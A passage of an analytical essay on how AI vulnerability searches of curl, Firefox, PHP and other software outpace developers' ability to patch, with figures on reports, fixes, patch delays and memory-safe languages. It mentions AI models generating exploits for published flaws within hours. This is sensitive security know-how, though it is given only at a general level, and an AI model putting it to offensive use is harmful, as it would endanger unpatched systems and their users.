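The 12% figure makes developers look slower than they are, because some reports are too recent for anyone to have dealt with them. But 1,596 reports had gone out by 22 May, more than five months before the second count. Even if all 629 fixes were for those reports, which is very unlikely, developers would have fixed only 39% of them. Some reports don't need a fix, because they are false alarms or describe bugs that no normal use can reach. Developers may also have repaired some flaws without Anthropic noticing. They had replied to 3,635 reports, or 71%.

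Schneier found the low number of fixes in the first update suspicious and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. But secrecy is normal at this stage. Anthropic follows a convention under which finders publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. The developers' workload probably explains most of the backlog of unfixed flaws.

Firefox shows how quickly flaws can be fixed when enough people work on them. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. The monthly figures that Willison reproduces total 258 for all of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to this effort, and others checked the findings, tested the fixes and managed the releases.

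Like most projects, curl has a small core team. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, according to Willison's *The pressure* (2026), which quotes Stenberg at length. The invented reports that had wasted the team's time had almost disappeared, but good reports are harder to deal with because someone has to read and answer them. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to rest. Since 26 October it has asked finders to publicly post any flaw of low or medium severity before a fix exists, in the hope that outsiders will help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time, but he sees no alternative.

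Larger projects are also slowing down. ITPro reports that the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, postponed a release from 29 October to 19 November to fit in the bug fixes, which had risen by 86% since the previous version. Most of those bugs may be unrelated to security, but the delay still held up any security fix waiting for that release.

AI could take over some of the repair work, but so far it seems better at finding flaws than at fixing them. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports, several with a proposed fix. Stenberg writes that a few of these fixes were almost exactly right, but that more often a person had to work out the repair. One report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A repair also has to leave everything else working, a requirement that held up the PHP developers for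 two years. For this reason, Schneier expects in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that patching flaws will remain harder than finding them.

### From fix to server

Attackers can now study a fix much faster than most owners install it. Burt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* that Mythos can produce an exploit for a published flaw within that time. Verizon reported a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully. If developers wrote every fix a week sooner, an owner who takes 43 days to install it would be exposed to attackers for just as long.

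That median is also close to the 45 days that finders usually wait after a fix before publishing the details. Nearly half of the repairs in Verizon's data would still have been unfinished when the details appeared. The wait protects users of open-source software even less, because anyone can read the changed code on the day of the fix. Schneier hopes that AI will shorten the delay in installing fixes by testing each update on a copy of the customer's system, since large organisations often wait for fear that an update will break something. That would help owners who have a test system and someone to run it.

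Sometimes an owner wants to update and can't. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power company whose scanner had found an old, vulnerable copy of curl's library on a Windows machine. The company asked his team to update it. The team had fixed the flaws long before, but another application had installed that copy, and only that application's makers could replace it without risking a crash. Stenberg estimates that curl's library runs in thirty billion installations, most of them inside other people's products, so after curl is fixed, many other products still have to be updated.

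For some devices, such as the discontinued wireless access point in Forescout's study, no maker is left to write a patch. Other equipment still has a maker but can stay in service for many years. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* reports that Siemens has found controllers affected by Forescout's findings in three of its building automation product lines. Forescout's chief executive, Barry Mainz, says that owners should prioritize containing the risk over patching, for example by keeping such devices off the open internet. His company sells products for that purpose, but it is hard to think of better advice for a device without a maker.

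### What new code adds

Even perfect repair of old code would not empty the supply if developers kept adding flaws faster. Each year the number of flaws in a program changes by

**change = (thousands of new lines × flaws per thousand lines) − flaws removed**

Suppose a project removes 50 flaws a year and adds 200,000 lines of code with 0.1 flaws per thousand lines. The new code adds 20 flaws, so the total falls by 30. If AI helps the project write three times as much code at twice the flaw rate, the new code adds 120 flaws and the total rises by 70. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the amount of AI-written code matters as much as its quality.

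Schneier wrote in April 2026 that programs written by AI on request are "generally filled with vulnerabilities", partly because the people who request them don't understand security. He gives an example but no measured rate. The vinext audit supports him, but it covered only one experimental program. He also thinks such programs are harder to attack from outside than their quality suggests. If the online bookshop has AI write a program for its own stockroom, attackers can't download a copy to study, and an exploit for it works against only that shop. But some of these programs will stay in use for years, and some will end up in shared libraries where attackers can read them.

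Programmers can also rule out some flaws in advance. A *memory-safe* language, such as Rust, checks or restricts how a program uses memory, so most kinds of memory corruption can't occur in ordinary code. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Its developers had left most of the old C and C++ code in place and written a growing share of new code in safer languages. This gives the fifth premise some support, because it suggests that a large project can shrink the supply of flaws without rewriting its existing code.

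How much a memory-safe language would help depends on the program. Curl is written in C, and by mid-November 2026 its team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. By Stenberg's count, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17.3%. The other 67 were mistakes that a programmer can make in any language. This count gives every flaw equal weight, but the memory flaws may matter most to an attacker. Two curl flaws were rated high in the five years before October 2026, and the later one was a memory overflow. The five nginx flaws and the PHP2Shell pair were also all memory errors, so Rust would have helped those two programs far more than curl in 2026.

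In November someone published a Rust version of curl that AI agents had written for a claimed $8,600, turning 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in about three weeks. During those weeks, Stenberg's team made a little over 200 bug fixes to the original, a few of them for vulnerabilities, and the rewrite had none of them. Stenberg is obviously attached to his own program, but his objection is sound, because a rewrite removes one class of flaw and then needs the same maintenance as the original, and there may be no one to do it.

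*Formal verification* goes further than a safer language by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof covering about 8,700 lines of C, which ruled out memory corruption in that code. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level start-up code worked correctly, and it did not cover programs running on the kernel. A bookshop application on seL4 could still show one customer's invoice to another. If an attacker took over that application, though, the kernel could stop them from reaching the rest of the machine. The proof took years of expert work, and curl alone has more than twenty times as much code as the proof covered.

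### Searching the same code again

If a program were running out of flaws, repeated searches of it should find fewer each time. Curl is the best place to test this, because so many people have searched it and Stenberg publishes the results. The rows of the table overlap because the flaws listed for each release come from every finder.

| Search or release | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| AISLE's AI system, late 2025 | 5 |
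| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 1 |
| Early summer release | 18 |
| Late summer release | 9 |
| October release | 22, one of high severity |
| Anthropic's scanning service, November | 5, all of low severity |

The first half of the table shows why one search that finds little is weak evidence that few flaws remain. Mythos Preview found a single vulnerability in curl in May. According to AISLE, which sells AI searches, that news set off a wave of research that ended in 18 vulnerabilities, a record for a curl release. Other searches in the meantime were disappointing. Stenberg told his mailing list on 12 June that an engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, had spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues, of which the curl team had confirmed one as a vulnerability by then.

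The numbers since then have risen and fallen for reasons unrelated to supply. The late summer release covered the month in which the team took no reports, and some of those reports probably arrived in time for October. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the October release would fix the first high-severity flaw since 2023, so a serious flaw had survived roughly a year of AI searches by several companies. In May, Stenberg had written, in a passage Willison quotes, that almost nobody was finding terrible flaws in curl any more.

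The November scan looks more like depletion. It produced 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the team confirmed five (11%), a lower share than the year's average. Another 36 were bugs with no effect on security. But by then the team had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it would have confirmed more of the same reports in the spring. About a third of all the vulnerabilities ever confirmed in curl also date from 2026. Curl's list of security fixes stood at 215 after the late summer release and grew by 22 in October.

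In Firefox, each new model generation found more vulnerabilities than the last. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 that Mythos Preview found as high severity. Fuzzing and other methods that don't use AI models also kept finding flaws. They accounted for roughly 37 of April's fixes, more than the 2025 monthly average from all sources combined. Mozilla was searching harder than usual that spring, so these results don't prove that Firefox had as many undiscovered flaws as ever, but they make it hard to argue that it had few.

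The evidence for other programs is thinner. Microsoft's search led to 59 bug reports for parts of the Linux kernel. ITPro later reported OpenAI's claim that a new model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in the kernel. The counts are hard to compare because the searches covered different amounts of code, and OpenAI was promoting the model. Anthropic's dashboard lists a memory flaw rated critical in OpenSSL, which researchers have studied for decades, but a single flaw is little evidence of how many remain.

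Jake Williams, a security specialist at Hunter Strategy, expects more old bugs to surface but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit", as The Vanguard USA reports. Others think that every stronger model opens a new layer of flaws that its predecessors couldn't reach. The search model described earlier is consistent with both views, because a better AI model makes some hard-to-find flaws easy to find. Whether the supply runs down depends on whether each new layer is smaller than the last. Firefox is the only program covered here with results for two generations of models. The second generation found about twelve times as many flaws as the first, but more effort went into the search, and two results are too few to establish a trend.

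Holley has a reason to expect the supply of flaws to run out. Mozilla says it has seen no bug from Mythos Preview that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If flaws that no human could find are rare, a model that matches the best researchers can already find the last large group of flaws. The PHP flaw doesn't fit this argument well, because Wiz's researcher thought no human attacker could have exploited it. If he is right, stronger models can exploit flaws that people would have given up on, so the supply isn't limited to what humans could exploit.

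### Maintained and abandoned software

The present is probably the worst period for a well-maintained program, because old flaws are being found faster than developers can fix them, and each fix exposes the servers that have not yet installed it. The situation could improve later. Mozilla plans to have its AI system check every change before it enters Firefox, so that new flaws would seldom reach users. Each search would then reduce the number of old flaws left, although Mozilla would have to search the whole browser again whenever a stronger model appeared, preferably before attackers gained access to that model.

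Mozilla has also reduced the supply in a way that isn't reflected in counts of fixes. Outside researchers had escaped several times from the isolated process in which Firefox displays a page by tampering with template objects that the browser's own code relies on. Instead of repairing each case, Mozilla locked these templates by default, which also works against flaws that nobody has found yet. Its engineers saw in the logs of their AI searches that the lock had stopped many attempts to use this route.

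Isolation makes each repair more effective, because an attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside the isolated process and another to get out. If Firefox had ten usable flaws of each kind, an attacker could combine them in 100 ways. Fixing half of each kind would leave 25. Many web servers have less of this protection between the first flaw and the data an attacker wants. For example, an attacker who can read the bookshop's database through its application doesn't need a second flaw to escape an isolated process.

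Nobody writes fixes for abandoned software, so every improvement in AI's ability to find flaws in it helps only attackers. Much other software is maintained in some places and not in others. An old PHP version may be safe at a hosting company that repairs it but exposed at one that doesn't, and many products contain outdated copies of curl even though its developers maintain it well. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old systems that defenders can search but not reliably repair, and suggests using AI filters to block attacks before they reach the vulnerable program.
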